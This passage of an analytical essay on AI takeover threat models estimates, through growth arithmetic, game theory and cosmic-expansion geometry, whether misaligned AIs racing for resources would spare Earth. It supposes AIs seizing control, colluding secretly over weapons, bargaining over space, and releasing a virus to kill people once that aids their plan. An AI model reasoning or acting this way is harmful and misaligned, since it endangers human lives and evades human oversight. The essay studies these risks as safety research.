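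Soares replied that he doesn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain an advantage large enough to end such a fight quickly. If Soares is right, one AI soon takes control and the race ends before it does much damage. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt thinks a race would override a slight concern for people only if the AIs can't coordinate and any AI that tried to keep people alive would lose a substantial share of its resources.

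### What a month loses in a race

Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size, each doubling every week. One pauses for four weeks to protect Earth while the other keeps building. The second AI's industry is then 2⁴ = 16 times larger. If they then divide space in proportion to the size of their industries, the AI that paused gets one seventeenth of it, or 6 percent, instead of half, a loss of 88 percent. A patient AI with no rivals would lose about one part in 60 billion by pausing for a month.

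In general, an AI that pauses for a time *t* while an equal rival keeps doubling every *D* ends up with a share of

1 / (1 + 2^(*t*/*D*))

For a pause of one calendar month, this gives the following results.

| Doubling time | The rival becomes larger by a factor of | Share left to the AI that paused | Part of its original half that it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1,100 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 10 days | 8 | 11% | 78% |
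| 1 month | 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 7 months | 1.10 | 47.5% | 5% |
| 1 year | 1.06 | 48.6% | 3% |

Even in the last row, the loss is far too large for an AI that would give up only a millionth of its resources for people.

Slow growth may help less than it appears to in the table, because it would also make the delay longer. In the worst case, an AI would move into space with a thousandth of the industry it could have had on the ground, leaving it a thousand times smaller than a rival that stayed, whether industry doubled every three days or every year. The AI would lose less if it kept some industry on Earth or if its factories on the Moon grew just as fast.

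Pausing also wouldn't save Earth, since the rival's waste heat would ruin the planet anyway. An AI acting alone could still shelter or upload people, but this too would slow it down. In the example with weekly doublings, an AI that spent 1 percent of its output on a rescue for four weeks would lose about 1.4 percent of its share of space. Greenblatt's more caring AIs might refuse, since they would give up only a little over a thousandth of their resources.

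*The strategy-stealing assumption* describes a more hopeful argument about competition. If people controlled 99 percent of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controlled 1 percent, people could form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, they should keep 99 percent. The argument works only if each group can copy the AI's strategy. An AI that wants to spare Earth can't copy a rival that ruins the planet, so the argument doesn't guarantee that it would keep its share.

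### When a lead is decisive

A sixteenfold lead isn't always decisive. If both industries keep doubling every week, the ratio stays at 16, and the smaller AI is always four weeks behind.

The gap widens if larger economies grow faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this could happen between countries once machines do all the work, because a country could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. The essay illustrates this with the formula

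*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size and *k* sets the pace. Output becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*kY*₀), which comes sooner for a larger economy. By the time this happened to an AI with a sixteenfold lead, its rival would have grown by only 7 percent. Real industries would hit physical limits first, but the smaller AI might already be irrelevant.

Copying narrows the gap, since a follower can adopt technologies that the leader had to invent. Forethought is least sure about how far this goes. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a similar disagreement about the first country to develop AGI. On one view, its lead erodes as rivals invest and imitate, while on the other, it might entrench itself permanently. Copying would help a smaller AI less than it helps a poor country today, because even after copying every design, the AI would still have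 a sixteenth of the factories.

An AI with a temporary lead can make it permanent by taking unclaimed resources. If it took most of the Solar System while it was ahead, it would remain richer after its rival caught up in technology. Forethought leaves open whether the leader could take more than its proportional share.

Farther out, the leader might take everything. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers two groups that set out from the same place at the same time. The richer group can use its extra energy to send faster probes to every destination the other has chosen, so it always arrives first. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a claimed system, because the owner could destroy its resources first. The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a handful of good targets, but the richer one would do the same if it found out. On these assumptions, the AI that paused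 might get nothing instead of a seventeenth.

But dust and radiation limit how fast probes can travel. If both AIs can reach that limit, extra wealth doesn't make their probes any faster, and an AI that launches a month before its rival arrives everywhere a month earlier. Below the limit, a tiny gain in speed makes up for a late launch, as it does for an AI with no rivals.

The richer group can also lose the race by making a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival's slower probes would take 361 years to go directly, but the rival first gathers resources from nearby stars, then travels faster and arrives after 214 years.

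A lead would matter least if the AIs had divided space in advance and could enforce the division. The smaller AI would then fill its half four weeks late and lose only about a sixty-billionth of it, so sparing Earth would be almost as small a sacrifice as it is for an AI with no rivals.

### Could the AIs agree to spare Earth?

Without a division of space, the two AIs face these outcomes.

| | The other AI holds back | The other AI keeps building |
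|---|---|---|
| **This AI holds back** | It gets half of space, and Earth survives | It gets 6%, and Earth is ruined |
| **This AI keeps building** | It gets 94%, and Earth is ruined | It gets half, and Earth is ruined |

If both AIs care slightly about people, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather hold back together than build together, but if one holds back, the other gains 44 percent of space by building. It will therefore build unless it values Earth more than that share of space.

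Even an AI that meant to keep its word would have to be almost certain that the other AI would too. Suppose it would give up a millionth of its share for people. By holding back, it gains the equivalent of that millionth if the other AI complies and loses 88 percent of its share if the other AI cheats for four weeks. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance of being cheated is about one in a million or less.

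Factories large enough to warm the planet would be hard to hide, because they would glow in the infrared and the other AI could watch for them with satellites. A cheater caught after a day would have grown by 10 percent and raised its share from 50 to 52.5 percent, while one caught after an hour would have reached 50.1 percent. Even that smaller gain is much larger than a millionth, so the agreement also needs a penalty. The other AI might destroy the offending factories, or the cheater might forfeit some of its territory in space.

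Weapons and factories beyond Earth would be harder to check. They need not harm Earth directly, but an AI that suspected a hidden arsenal might abandon the agreement to protect itself.

Cheating is more tempting when there are more parties. If one of ten equal AIs cheats for four weeks, its share rises from 10 to 64 percent. There are also more AIs to watch, and a greater chance that one of them doesn't care about Earth at all.

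An AI that cares about sparing Earth could offer galaxies to an indifferent one in return for holding back. If the two had an enforceable agreement dividing the cosmos, each would lose about a sixth of a galaxy on average from a month's delay, so one extra galaxy would more than compensate the indifferent AI. But the indifferent AI could demand far more if it knew how much the other cared.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by a forecasting group, includes a bargain of this sort. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have secretly gained control of conventional and biological weapons but would probably lose an all-out war. They offer to leave Earth to Elara-3, an AI that serves the United States, in return for most of space. They ask for more than their strength justifies because they know that Elara-3 wants to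 avoid deaths and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. Deep-2 gets half of space, and the other two get a quarter each. No AI has completed a takeover at this point, so people still have a powerful ally in the negotiations. If misaligned AIs alone had taken over, one of them would have to care enough about Earth to bargain for it.

The three AIs enforce the deal by jointly designing a fourth, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's AI chips. Making suitable chips takes nearly a year. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90 percent of the computing power used for AI, cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips and station foreign inspectors in data centres. They hope to keep undeclared computing power below 5 percent of the total. Even at the end, the AIs aren't entirely sure that Consensus-1 will honour the division of space, because they too find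 it hard to give a new AI the goals they want.

An industry that doubled every week would double 52 times in a year, and Earth would be uninhabitable long before the chips were ready. The AIs in the scenario have time only because they reach their agreement before rapid industrial growth begins. AIs that waited until their factories were doubling every week would need a way to enforce an agreement within days.

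Parties might keep to an agreement partly because each fears being the next victim. Forethought imagines 100 equal parties, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Parties that saw this coming might prefer a rule that nobody pushes anyone out. Forethought adds that this might fail, for example if a bloc took the risk anyway or could credibly promise never to split. Such a rule would protect the weaker AIs, but it would protect people only if the AIs counted them as a party.

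### Rivals from other stars

An AI with no rivals left on Earth might still have some elsewhere. Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that if nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled territory, the colonists at the frontier will eventually be those whose strategies keep up the highest average speed. *The Great Filter* similarly argues that colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long will come to be outnumbered by others.

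This selection needs many generations of colonies, each launching the next. Sandberg notes that there are far fewer generations if probes cross great distances in one trip. Sparing Earth would also delay all of the AI's colonies equally, so none would fall behind the others, though the AI might still fall behind aliens.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate how soon the AI could meet alien rivals. They assume that life must pass several very unlikely steps to reach humanity's level, so the chance of success by a given date rises steeply with time. Most advanced life should then appear long after today, which makes humanity strangely early. They explain this with "grabby" aliens, who expand fast, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there, so humanity had to appear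 before they filled the universe. People don't see these aliens because they expand at close to the speed of light and would arrive soon after becoming visible. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby aliens already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume and that humanity's descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

The effect of a month's delay follows from simple geometry. Two civilisations that expand towards each other at the same speed and start together meet halfway. If one starts late by a time *d*, the border moves towards it by half the distance its probes cover in that time. If it has neighbours on every side and would have met them after a time *t*, it loses a fraction of its volume equal to about

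1.5 × *d* / *t*

For a month's delay, this comes to 6 parts in 10 billion if the meeting is 200 million years away and 6 parts in 100 billion if it is 2 billion years away. That is roughly 4 to 40 times what the AI would lose to the expansion of the universe alone, but less than a billionth. A month matters much less here than in a race on Earth because the settled volume grows with the cube of time instead of doubling every week.

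Aliens also reduce the number of galaxies the AI could settle. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each grabby civilisation will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, far fewer than the 20 billion within reach. The AI would then lose at most about 2 billion stars by delaying a month, compared with 25 billion if it had the reachable universe to itself. Like impatience, alien rivals therefore increase the fraction lost but reduce the number of stars lost.

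The aliens could be closer than this. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that if machines expand without visibly changing the regions they occupy, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is coming. If the AI would meet the aliens in only a million years, delaying a month would lose it about one part in 8 million of its resources. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for people would still wait, but one willing to give up only a billionth would not.

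Agreements may be harder to keep across cosmic distances. Sandberg warns that once settlers are too far apart to enforce rules, bad rules or none could lead to enormous waste. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson argues that how settlers treat their surroundings depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. AIs that wanted a lasting division of space would have to design their probes to respect it before launch, when they were also deciding what to do with Earth.

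### Deaths in the struggle for power

AIs could also kill people before any of them has won. Christiano expects that weak AIs might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats. Such AIs might also struggle to ensure that people were harmless without killing them.

A very slight concern for people would do little to prevent these deaths, as Greenblatt acknowledges. Suppose mass killing would raise an AI's chance of a successful takeover by one percentage point. To a patient AI with no rivals in space, that increase is worth 1 percent of the reachable universe, or 600 million times what it would lose by pausing for a month. The AI would spare people only if it cared about them enough to give that up. If mass killing would lower its chance of success, even an AI with no concern for people would avoid it.

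The death toll therefore depends on the AI's tactics. One reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI only slightly cleverer than humanity would have to fear missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Once it had enough robots to do without people, killing them with a virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. The reader thought people would survive only if one AI became so powerful so quickly that it could easily spare them. The reader added that those who expect survivors tend to think such a rapid rise is unlikely.

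Greenblatt, who thinks mass killing could backfire, pointed to *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project. By the time the AI in that scenario killed large numbers of people, the killing hardly affected its prospects. He also questioned whether killing 90 percent of people would improve an AI's odds much more than killing 30 percent.

Greenblatt thinks that if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, one of them is more likely to benefit from something like a pandemic, even if most would not. The reader thought the number of AIs mattered less than how powerful the strongest one was. Greenblatt seems right about failed attempts, since an AI could release a virus without being the strongest or winning. But competition could also help people, since Thompson's model suggests that AIs competing for human labour may treat people better.

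Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce these deaths without preventing a takeover in the long run. Defences against engineered pandemics are a plausible example. They might save many lives during a failed takeover attempt, but they would not stop an AI that succeeded from overheating the planet.
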